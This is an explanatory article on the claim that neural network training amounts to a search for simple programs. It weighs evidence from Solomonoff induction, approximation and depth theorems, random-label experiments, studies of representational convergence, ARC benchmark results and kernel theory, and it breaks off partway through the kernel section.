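# Deep learning as program synthesis: whether neural networks learn algorithms from data

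## Functions, programs and what is being claimed

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Current systems for recognising images, translating text and writing code use it. Engineers choose a network's layout and collect examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until it performs the task. Nobody writes down the rules by which the network works, and researchers disagree about whether it has learned an algorithm. Some hold that training is in effect a search for a simple program that explains the examples, so that a trained network runs an algorithm no person designed. Others hold that a network interpolates between its examples, or learns many narrow rules of thumb, and that "algorithm" is too strong a word for most of what results.

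The first view circulated informally for years. Furman (2026) gathered the evidence for it into one long essay, *Deep learning as program synthesis*, and described the view as common among researchers at the leading AI companies but not generally accepted in machine learning.

### How a network learns

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic and outputs numbers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Once the weights are fixed, the network is one definite mapping from inputs to outputs.

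The loss is a single number that measures how far those outputs lie from the right answers on the training examples. With n examples, inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, a common choice is the mean squared error,

L(w) = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f_w(xᵢ))²

where w stands for all the weights together and f_w for the mapping that they produce.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many thousands of times. The method is local because it uses only the slope at the current weights and no information about better settings far away.

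Generalisation is good performance on inputs that were absent from the training examples. A low training loss does not guarantee it, and logic alone cannot provide it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function f maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and the data show that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions agree with these observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess that f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19 fits the data equally well and gives f(0) = 9.

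Something other than the data must determine which of these rules is learned. Researchers call this the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this bias cannot ultimately come from experience, because using past problems to learn which bias to use is itself a learning problem with the same difficulty. Much of the argument about neural networks is about what their inductive bias is.

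### One function, two programs

A function specifies only which output goes with each input. A program, or algorithm, is a procedure that computes outputs by composing simple steps, each of which acts on few inputs. Furman bases this definition on what the standard models of computation have in common. A Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time, and a logic gate takes two or three bits. If a single step could act on all the inputs at once, any table of answers would count as a one-step program, and the definition would exclude nothing.

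A lookup table can store the sums of all one million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, which takes about 11 million bits at 11 bits per sum. Children learn a different method at school. Working from right to left, they add the two digits in each column and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, and carry the rest to the next column. Each step depends on two digits and a carry, so the method needs only 200 cases, which are the same in every column.

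The table and the school method compute the same function on those million pairs, so no test confined to the pairs can tell them apart. They differ on 4,812 + 77, which has no row in the table but which the school method can handle with one more column. Damage also affects them differently. Erasing a row of the table spoils one sum, while corrupting the school method's case for "7 plus 8, nothing carried" spoils ten thousand, even counting only the sums where that case arises in the units column.

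A commenter on Furman's essay correctly objected that generalisation is a property of the function, so a lookup table and a procedure that agree on every input generalise equally well. Furman replied that the procedure still matters because gradient descent updates the weights, and two networks with different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to further training.

The same commenter noted that a neural network is trivially a program, since a computer runs it. The disputed claim is about the procedure that a particular setting of the weights carries out, which Furman calls the effective program. He compares the network to a type of chip made of generic logic blocks, which an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The network's architecture corresponds to the blocks, and its trained weights correspond to the configuration.

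### Simplicity as program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal computer, which is one that can run any program that any other computer can run. The length depends partly on which computer is chosen. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because one line of code can print it, whereas a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The million-row table of sums also has low complexity, because a few lines of code that carry out the school method of addition will print it. This is true even if somebody has stored the table row by row, because the complexity is a property of the table and doesn't depend on the procedure used to get the sums.

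Ray Solomonoff, one of three people who arrived independently at this measure in the 1960s, used the idea to define an ideal method of prediction. Solomonoff induction predicts by a weighted vote of all programs that fit the data so far, with shorter programs weighted more. The total weight behind a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gives an equivalent description. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when fair coin flips replace its program. The flips produce a particular 10-bit program with probability 1 in 1,024 and a particular 20-bit program with probability about 1 in a million, which explains the powers of two. The probability that the next symbol after x is a is M(xa)/M(x).

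Suppose only three programs fit the data, with lengths of 10, 12 and 20 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 1,024 to 256 to 1, so the shortest has about 80 per cent of the total weight. If it predicts 1 and the other two predict 0, the method gives 1 a probability of about 80 per cent. If the outcome is 0, the 10-bit program is eliminated and the 12-bit program has more than 99 per cent of the remaining weight.

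### What the ideal guarantees

The usual score for a predictor of this kind is the log loss. If the predictor gave probability q to the symbol that occurred, its loss is −log₂ q bits. The loss is zero when q is 1, one bit when q is one half, and about ten bits when q is one in a thousand.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a sceptical survey, gives a short proof of the method's main guarantee. If a computable predictor has weight w in the vote and assigns probability μ(x) to the whole sequence x, the vote's own probability for x is a sum that includes w·μ(x), so it is at least that large. Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that the vote's total loss is at most the predictor's total loss plus −log₂ w. A program of length ℓ has a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so −log₂ w is about ℓ. The vote's total loss on any sequence therefore exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the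 predictor's length in bits.

Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to write down, and the data is a sequence of a million binary symbols. Blind guessing has a total loss of a million bits. If the predictor uses some regularity in the sequence to reduce its loss to 200,000 bits, Solomonoff induction has a loss of at most about 201,000 bits, an excess of at most about a thousandth of a bit per symbol. Over a billion symbols, the total excess is still at most about 1,000 bits.

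The bound assumes nothing about where the data come from, so it avoids the circularity that Furman warns about in some supposed proofs of the method's optimality, which assume that a short program generated the data and conclude that one should favour short programs. But the bound weakens as the competing predictor gets longer. A predictor with a random million-symbol sequence written into its code has no loss on that sequence, but it is about a million bits long, so the bound allows the method a loss no better than guessing. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about specialised methods that carry a great deal of background information. The bound therefore guarantees little when the data are short or the competing predictor has a lot of information built in.

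### Why nobody can run it

Computing M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs eventually print x. Some programs run forever without printing it, and no general procedure can identify all of them, which is Turing's halting problem. Running more programs for longer gives steadily better lower estimates of M(x). But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and Sterkenburg shows that estimates of the ratio need not improve steadily, so we can't be sure the latest estimate is better than the one before.

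No computable predictor can match every computable rival up to a constant. Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a next symbol to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor's loss is then at least one bit per symbol, or at least a million bits over a million symbols. But the sequence is computable, so a rival that follows the same recipe predicts it with no loss, and that rival is only slightly longer than the predictor. A network with fixed weights is a computable predictor, so it cannot have the full guarantee either.

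An obvious fix is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones. Filan and colleagues study two "speed priors" that do this. Their own prior divides each program's weight by its running time, so a program that takes 1,024 steps loses as much weight as if it were ten bits longer. This prior is computable but impractical, because their method for computing it takes doubly exponential time (the exponent itself grows exponentially with the length of the data). The other, an earlier prior by Jürgen Schmidhuber, takes exponential time. They also prove that neither can be computed in polynomial time in general.

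The problem is the number of candidate programs, since there are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen characters of text. Filan and colleagues find an exception in Schmidhuber's version, which needs only polynomial time on sequences that are themselves easy to compute. But the underlying search divides its steps among all programs according to their length, so finishing a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps takes on the order of 2^ℓ × t steps in total. That total doubles with every extra bit of program, even though it may grow only modestly with the length of the data.

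### "Synthesis" or "induction"

"Program synthesis", the phrase in Furman's title, already had an established meaning in computer science. It refers to practical techniques for generating code from specifications, examples, human feedback or existing code, and the term has about 60 years of history. A commenter with a doctorate from a program synthesis laboratory read the essay with that meaning in mind and could not find its point. The commenter wrote that programs can be seen as fancy curves and asked what else there was to take away. The commenter suggested "program induction", the machine-learning term for treating learning from examples as learning programs.

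Furman conceded that "induction" was closer to the relevant literature but kept "synthesis". He answered that "induction" suggests predicting a sequence and fits badly with settings such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. More importantly, he expects gradient descent to construct a program piece by piece, whereas Solomonoff's method enumerates all programs. The commenter still disagreed about the word, since brute-force enumeration is a good synthesis technique and the first one taught in the laboratory's own course. But the commenter found that the essay read very differently with "Solomonoff induction" in place of "program synthesis", and then asked whether many people really doubted the thesis.

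The commenter was right about the established meaning, though usage in machine learning is looser than either of them suggested. Microsoft's research talk *Learning to Code* has "program induction" in its full title but describes its task as synthesising programs from examples of input and output. Those systems produce code, whereas the program that neural networks are said to learn would exist only in their weights.

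### Weak, middle and strong

People who say that networks learn programs may mean any of several things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weak claim is that some trained networks implement algorithms that nobody gave them. This is an existence claim, so researchers can establish it with one network by identifying the algorithm's steps inside it and confirming that the network depends on them.

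The middle claim is that networks which generalise usually do so because they have learned such algorithms. This is much harder to show. Striking cases don't establish that it usually happens, since researchers tend to publish the networks they managed to decipher. Nor do they establish that the algorithm explains the generalisation, since it may account for only part of a network's performance. The main alternative is that networks use heuristics, narrow rules that give right or nearly right answers on only some inputs. If heuristics explain most of the success of large networks, the middle claim is false, but the weak claim could still be true. Furman himself says the known cases do not show that networks always generalise by learning algorithms.

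The strong claim is that training approximates a search over all efficient programs, with a preference for simple ones. This differs from Solomonoff induction, whose weighted vote includes programs of any running time. For the claim to hold, networks must be able to express such programs, training must prefer the simple ones, and gradient descent must be able to reach them. Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) grants for the sake of argument that networks can represent algorithms, but denies that this settles the question. It argues that using more computation to fit a fixed body of data more accurately does not introduce a weighted vote over programs.

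Sterkenburg objects that "approximates" may have no real content here. For any computable method, one can choose a universal computer and a set of limits under which the method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. For the strong claim to be informative, its proponents have to specify their measure of simplicity in advance, then predict which solution a network will reach when two fit the training data perfectly.

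## The case that training searches for simple programs

Researchers linked neural networks to short programs long before large language models existed. In 1997 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who also proposed one of the speed priors, published *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*. His method searched through short, fast programs that each wrote out a network's weights, looking for programs whose networks fitted the training examples. It did not use gradient descent. On toy problems, the resulting networks generalised better than those produced by other learning algorithms of the time, but searching through programs explicitly took too much computation for larger problems.

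Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to ordinary training in a 2023 talk, *An Observation on Generalization*, which started from compression. A predictor's log loss on a file is roughly the number of bits needed to store the file using that predictor, so better prediction means a smaller file. The best possible compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data. Sutskever proposed that gradient descent on a large network is a practical approximation to this compressor, because a network is a kind of small computer and training searches over what it computes.

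OpenAI's 2025 discussion of its GPT-4.5 model includes a shorter version of the argument. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked why unsupervised learning (learning from raw data without labelled answers) works. Dan Selsam answered that the reason is compression, then described Solomonoff induction as the ideal intelligence. *Deep learning as program synthesis* opens with his reply.

Furman's January 2026 essay contains the fullest argument for the view. It starts from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. If so, some program describes whatever produced our observations, and a learner that searches over programs could in principle learn anything. Furman's main direct evidence is a small network that learned a trigonometric method for modular addition and an image classifier whose car detector combines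 detectors for wheels and windows.

Furman concedes that such clean cases are rare. He answers readers who take the mess inside most networks as evidence against him with a thought experiment adapted from the paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Neuroscientists study the chip of an old games console by measuring voltages and destroying single transistors. They find that one transistor helps to keep the score, draw a figure and play a sound, but they never discover the program the chip is running. This is a fair warning about the limits of such tools, but it also makes his claim hard to refute by looking inside networks. His case therefore depends heavily on his indirect arguments about approximation, generalisation and convergence.

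### Approximation

A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million inputs. It is not obvious that a network of practical size can represent, even roughly, the function that maps such photographs to the word "cat". The textbook answer is the universal approximation theorem, which covers networks with a single layer of units between input and output, where each unit applies the same continuous, non-polynomial rule to its total input. Given enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous function to within any error greater than zero, everywhere on a closed and bounded region.

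The network size required by the universal approximation theorem can be impossibly large. One way to approximate an arbitrary function is with a lookup table that divides the input region into small cells and stores a value for each. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 cells and a million inputs need 10^1,000,000. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is known as the curse of dimensionality. Furman adds that polynomials have a similar guarantee, so the theorem is no reason to prefer neural networks.

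A cleverer construction would not help. In 1989 Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved a lower bound for any method that must approximate all functions of a given smoothness, provided that the method's parameters vary continuously with the target function. The number of parameters N needed for an error of ε satisfies

N ≥ C · ε^(−d/r)

where d is the number of inputs, r is the number of derivatives that the functions are known to have, and C does not depend on ε. Suppose for illustration that C is 1, r is 2 and the permitted error is 0.1. Then two inputs require ten parameters, 20 inputs require ten billion, and a million inputs require 10^500,000.

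Real networks work with only millions or billions of weights, so the functions they learn cannot be arbitrary. Furman infers that these functions have structure, which he identifies as compositionality, meaning that they can be built from simple steps. He supports this with a result about Boolean circuits, which combine bits through gates such as AND and NOT. A network unit that replaces negative totals with zero can compute the AND of two bits a and b as max(0, a + b − 1). Subtracting the result from 1 gives NAND, and any circuit can be built from NAND gates alone. A network therefore needs about one unit per gate to reproduce a circuit, plus some to carry values from layer to layer. If the circuit's size grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, like n² or n³, so does the network's.

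The rest of the argument comes from depth separation theorems, which identify functions that deep networks can represent with few units but shallow networks can represent only with exponentially many. Sawtooth functions are one example. The rule that turns x into 2x when x is between 0 and ½, and into 2 − 2x when x is between ½ and 1, has a graph with a single tooth. Reapplying the rule to its output doubles the number of teeth each time, so twenty applications give 524,288 teeth with 1,048,576 straight edges. Each application takes two units, so a deep network needs only 40. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can add at most one bend to the graph, so the same sawtooth takes more than a million units. Furman observes that the functions for which depth gives a large advantage are consistently ones that a step-by-step procedure computes.

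The lower bound excludes only arbitrary smooth functions, so it does not show that networks learn programs in particular. A function can also avoid the bound if its smoothness r rises in proportion to its number of inputs d, which keeps the exponent d/r fixed, or if it depends on only five of its million inputs. Furman grants that the structure could be something other than compositionality and treats the depth theorems as evidence, not proof. They are fairly weak evidence, because mathematicians built many of the functions in them by composition in order to prove the theorems. Whether recognising a cat resembles computing a sawtooth is an empirical question. In the comments, Furman treats the question of why reality should be compositional as essentially equivalent to the physical Church–Turing thesis, but that thesis guarantees only that a program exists, and the program might be enormous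 or too slow to be useful.

The converse of the circuit result also holds. A circuit of moderate size can evaluate a network of moderate size whose weights have limited precision. So any function that a practical network represents has an efficient program, namely the network itself, and this would be true even if every network worked by interpolating between its examples. The approximation argument establishes the first thing the strong claim requires, that networks of moderate size can express efficient programs, but it leaves open whether training produces them.

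### Generalisation

The network in the last argument has far more weights than it needs, which is dangerous according to classical theory. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out this theory for philosophers. The theory uses a measure of the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels on the examples. By its central theorem, the capacity is finite if and only if, with enough data, the gap between a function's error on the training data and its error on new data from the same source is reliably small for every function in the class at once. This guarantee is stronger when the capacity is lower, but modern networks have so much capacity that it becomes empty.

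Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how large it is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one. They trained standard networks on the true and the random labels with the same training settings. The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors across the whole image. In the other two networks, every unit receives input from the whole preceding layer.

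| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
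| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing gives 10 per cent on the test. The networks memorised meaningless labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. A larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on more than a million ImageNet photographs randomly labelled with 1,000 categories. The networks could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but test accuracy fell steadily as the fraction rose.

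The same architecture generalises when trained on true labels but not on random ones, so capacity cannot explain the difference. Furman attributes it to a preference for simple programs. A fairly short program can predict the true labels from regularities such as pointed ears and whiskers, and training finds it. Random labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits of information, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can reproduce them. Training then has to produce something close to a lookup table. The account also covers partly random labels, which a program can fit with a rule plus a list of exceptions.

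Furman uses the same preference to explain why larger networks work better. Extra weights enlarge the space of programs, including bad ones, but a learner that prefers simple programs will ignore the bad ones and more easily find the good one. This preference explains why extra weights need not do harm, but they help only if larger networks make simple programs easier to find, which Furman assumes without deriving. He also acknowledges that a preference for simplicity is useless unless real tasks tend to have simple solutions.

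However, much cruder learners behave in the same way. A method that simply copies the label of the most similar training image does not search for programs. It still fits random labels perfectly and does no better than chance on new images, and it beats chance when trained on true labels. Zhang and colleagues report a related result for Gaussian kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum over the training examples, with nearby examples counting for more. On small data sets, these methods also generalised well without an explicit penalty on complexity. The random-label experiment therefore shows that real data have structure and that networks exploit it, but many kinds of learner would pass the same test.

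The table also shows that Inception and the fully connected network with three hidden layers have similar numbers of weights and fit the training data perfectly, but their test accuracies differ by 33 points. Randomly cropping the training images raises Inception's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.31 per cent. A commenter on Furman's essay argued that the importance of architecture and such tricks is hard to reconcile with a universal preference for simplicity, and suggests an additional bias suited to the domain. One could answer that the architecture determines the language in which a program's length is measured. But then the engineers who chose a convolutional network supplied some of the knowledge about images, and the search is less general than the strong claim implies.

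Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explaining generalisation by the simplicity of the function that training returns. The classical theorem connects generalisation with the simplicity of a class of functions, whereas newer accounts use "simplicity" for some property of the individual function, such as small weights or a short description. In their view, no theorem connects these properties with generalisation, and using the same word makes this easy to miss.

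Under the classical theory, researchers can partly repair the guarantee by dividing an enormous class into a sequence of smaller ones before seeing the data. The guarantee is then stronger for functions from the lower-capacity classes. They could divide it by program length, because fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs have at most ℓ bits. Furman would then have to show that training on photographs returns functions with short programs, which the random-label experiment doesn't measure.

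### Convergence

Furman points out that different networks often solve the same task in related ways, even though training specifies only the task and not the method. For any input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called the layer's representation of that input. Networks that start from different random weights arrive at similar representations. For networks with different architectures, a simple linear transformation can often turn one's representations into the other's. The early layers of vision networks also resemble cells in the visual cortex of primates. Furman's explanation is that all these learners are converging on a small set of efficient programs, much as separate engineering traditions might each arrive at the arch.

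One of his examples, CLIP, does not support the point. This model for images and text places a photograph of a dog close to the phrase "a photo of a dog" because its designers trained it on matching pairs to do so. A better test compares networks that learned from images alone with networks that learned from text alone. Huh and colleagues ran this test in 2024 and proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality whatever kind of data they learn from. They used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each one, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. More capable language models had more overlap with vision models.

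Two groups re-examined this evidence in 2026. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations have nothing in common. Wider layers produce more accidental correlation in a fixed sample. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, recalculated the score each time and counted only agreement above what the shuffled data produced. They then correlated language models' ability with their agreement with vision models. When agreement was measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall geometry of two sets of representations, the correction reduced this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. When it was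 measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that models agree in any detail even about nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car because there is nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the average share of neighbours common to a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The vision model could now find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car. On the same enlarged collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between images and text held up only when the number of neighbours compared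 grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of it. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the agreement that survived the correction by Gröger and colleagues may likewise concern broad categories.

It is also unclear whether more capable language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend line from older models predicted recent models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the recent models' average agreement did. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to next-word prediction. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gain levelled off by 100 to 250 words.

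The remaining evidence shows strong convergence among networks that learn from the same kind of data and coarse agreement across different kinds. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) takes a more favourable view than Koepke and colleagues and calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, though it also reports that there is no consensus about what the representations converge to.

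The causes are also disputed. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) discusses a rival to the simplicity explanation, the capacity hypothesis, which holds that larger networks can implement a wider range of solutions, so the ranges of two architectures are more likely to overlap. Architecture also seems to matter. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that architecture type predicts agreement between the middle layers of language models better than the company or the origin of the training data does. That result is based on CKA, one of the scores that network size can inflate, and the nearest-neighbour measure was inconclusive.

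Even perfect convergence between networks' representations would be only indirect evidence that they learn programs. A representation is what a procedure works on, and two procedures can use the same representation differently. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions of variation in a data set, gives the same directions each time it is run on the same data, but it does not search over programs. Koepke and colleagues say broad agreement is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Furman himself leaves open whether convergence reflects the problems or a tendency of gradient descent, and he allows that networks may reach a family of related programs instead of a single best one. The 2026 results fit this looser claim better, at least for comparisons between images and text.

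### Whether the claim is trivial

The commenter from the program synthesis laboratory took the thesis to mean only that programs are fancy curves. On that reading, it hardly needs this much support. People in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, already have a saying that learning programs is generalised curve-fitting.

Furman agrees it is almost trivially true that searching for programs is a kind of function fitting. He is defending the converse, that a generic method of function fitting can behave like Solomonoff induction. That would be surprising, because nobody put program length into the loss and nobody knows an efficient way to search for short programs directly. He contrasts neural networks with linear regression and decision trees, where the practitioner chooses a narrow class of functions to suit the problem. As evidence that deep learning is more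 general, he cites what the computer scientist Rich Sutton calls the bitter lesson. In computer vision, for instance, researchers spent years designing feature extractors by hand, but networks that learned features from data outperformed them.

Furman also lists polynomial regression among the narrow methods, although polynomials of unlimited degree can approximate any continuous function too. Polynomials differ from neural networks in how large a representation some functions need. For example, the function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 30 input bits are 1 has more than a billion terms when written as a sum of products of the inputs, but 116 NAND gates or a network of modest size can compute it. Furman's converse is therefore a claim about which functions a method can represent compactly and which of those it finds, and it could be false on either point.

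The commenter remained unimpressed and asked what else networks could be doing, if not searching for compositional solutions with a bias towards simple ones. Furman answered that many people do doubt this, including professors who still describe language models as "stochastic parrots". But the commenter expected less than Furman's thesis claims. They thought networks would be about as modular as living things or evolved programs, with much strange coupling between the parts, and would find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest. A mild preference for simple solutions would support this view, but it would be far weaker than Solomonoff induction's steep penalty on program length.

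## The case that networks interpolate rather than find programs

Critics of the program view hold several different positions. François Chollet doubts that deep learning alone can handle an unfamiliar problem. Kernel theory describes networks that generalise without learning any features. Other critics accept that networks can represent algorithms but deny that predicting the next word amounts to Solomonoff induction. Some think ordinary statistics can fully explain generalisation. Evidence against one of these positions may not count against the others. None of them settles whether large models do arithmetic with collections of narrow heuristics, which researchers can only determine by examining the models' internals.

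### Smooth curves and discrete search

Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library, regards a trained network as a smooth surface fitted through its examples. Such a surface predicts well where examples are dense. A new photograph of a cat, for example, lies among thousands of similar ones, so a surface fitted to them will usually give the right answer.

Interpolation works badly for problems like parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in an input is odd or even. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so every input's nearest neighbours have the opposite label, and a learner that copies them is wrong every time. For such problems, Chollet recommends discrete search, in which a system assembles candidate programs from building blocks and tests them on the examples. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) proposes using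 deep learning and this kind of search together.

Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to measure this kind of adaptation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied, and the solver must apply the same rule to another grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so the solver has no dense set of examples to interpolate between. If Chollet is right, a system that only fits curves should fail at ARC however large it is.

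For years the results supported his view. Willison (2024) quotes his summary that scores on ARC-AGI-1, the original version, rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. Brute-force search through programs had reached up to 50 per cent years earlier. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.5, though far larger than its predecessors, scored only about 10 per cent, while people consistently scored above 95 per cent.

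In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so the format was familiar, but the test puzzles were not public. Chollet called the result a surprising and important step in the ability to adapt to new tasks.

Models have also solved or nearly solved the later versions of ARC-AGI. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 on the Standard harness, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC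 Prize, which Chollet co-founded. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and this one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The lower score is the appropriate one for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

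Astra's notes look much like programs. For each game, Astra invented a shorthand that recorded where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze game, added modules for combat and moving patrols, and used another script to check its predictions against what happened.

The Decoder reports that Chollet credits the progress since 2024 to test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its own state while working on a problem and so reprograms itself for each task. He has not concluded from this progress that curve-fitting is enough. When o3 appeared, he said that earlier language models had a large store of reusable functions but could not recombine them into a new program, and that OpenAI's o series had fixed this. In a later comment quoted by Willison, he described ARC-AGI-1 as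 the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible, so passing it is a low bar. In a post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize credited Astra with building "compact symbolic world models" of unfamiliar games but did not call it artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals.

Chollet's claim that new problems require program search has held up fairly well, but his doubts about deep learning have not. In the Standard harness, a trained network writes the notes, and the harness adds no program search of its own. A defender could reply that the network still interpolates at each step and that the program exists only in the notes, much as a person can do long addition on paper without holding the whole sum in mind. ARC scores cannot show whether the program is in the notes or in the weights. But "test-time adaptation"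 could describe almost any success, so defenders now need to specify in advance what a network will fail to do without it.

### Networks as kernel methods

The kernel account is more precise, because for some networks it is a theorem. A kernel is a formula K(x, x′) that gives a similarity score for two inputs. A kernel method predicts by comparing a new input x with every training input xᵢ and adding up the scores:

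f(x) = b + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Suppose there are two training examples, with coefficients a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1. If the new input has a similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.2 to the second, the prediction is b + 0.9 − 0.2 = b + 0.7. Training sets the coefficients but doesn't change the similarity formula.

To see how a network can turn into a kernel method, let g(x) be the list of slopes that show how much the network's output for x would change with a slight increase in each weight. Let eᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to the output on training example i. For squared error, eᵢ is proportional to the output minus the right answer. A tiny step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to −Σ eᵢ g(xᵢ). The resulting change in the output for x comes from multiplying each weight's change by its slope in g(x) and adding up. During training, therefore,

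rate of change of f(x) = −Σ eᵢ K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = g(x) · g(xᵢ)

This K is called the tangent kernel. It is large when the same weights matter for both inputs, so correcting the answer on xᵢ also changes the answer on x.

The tangent kernel generally changes during training because the slopes depend on the weights, but in a very wide network it hardly changes. This is called the "lazy" regime. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from m units, each divided by √m, as is common in the theory. The slope for each weight is then roughly 1/√m. If m weights each move by about 1/√m in a helpful direction, the output changes by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1, which is enough to correct an answer. With a million units, each weight needs to move by only about a thousandth. Each unit then behaves almost as it did before training, so the slopes stay close to those set by the random starting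 weights.

With K fixed, adding up all the small changes gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where f₀ is the untrained network and aᵢ is minus the accumulated value of eᵢ, the same for every x. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) includes a proof that gradient descent on fixed features, with small enough steps, ends at the standard solution known as kernel regression. In its high-dimensional setting the outcome is humbler still, since the kernel model behaves like a linear one throughout training.

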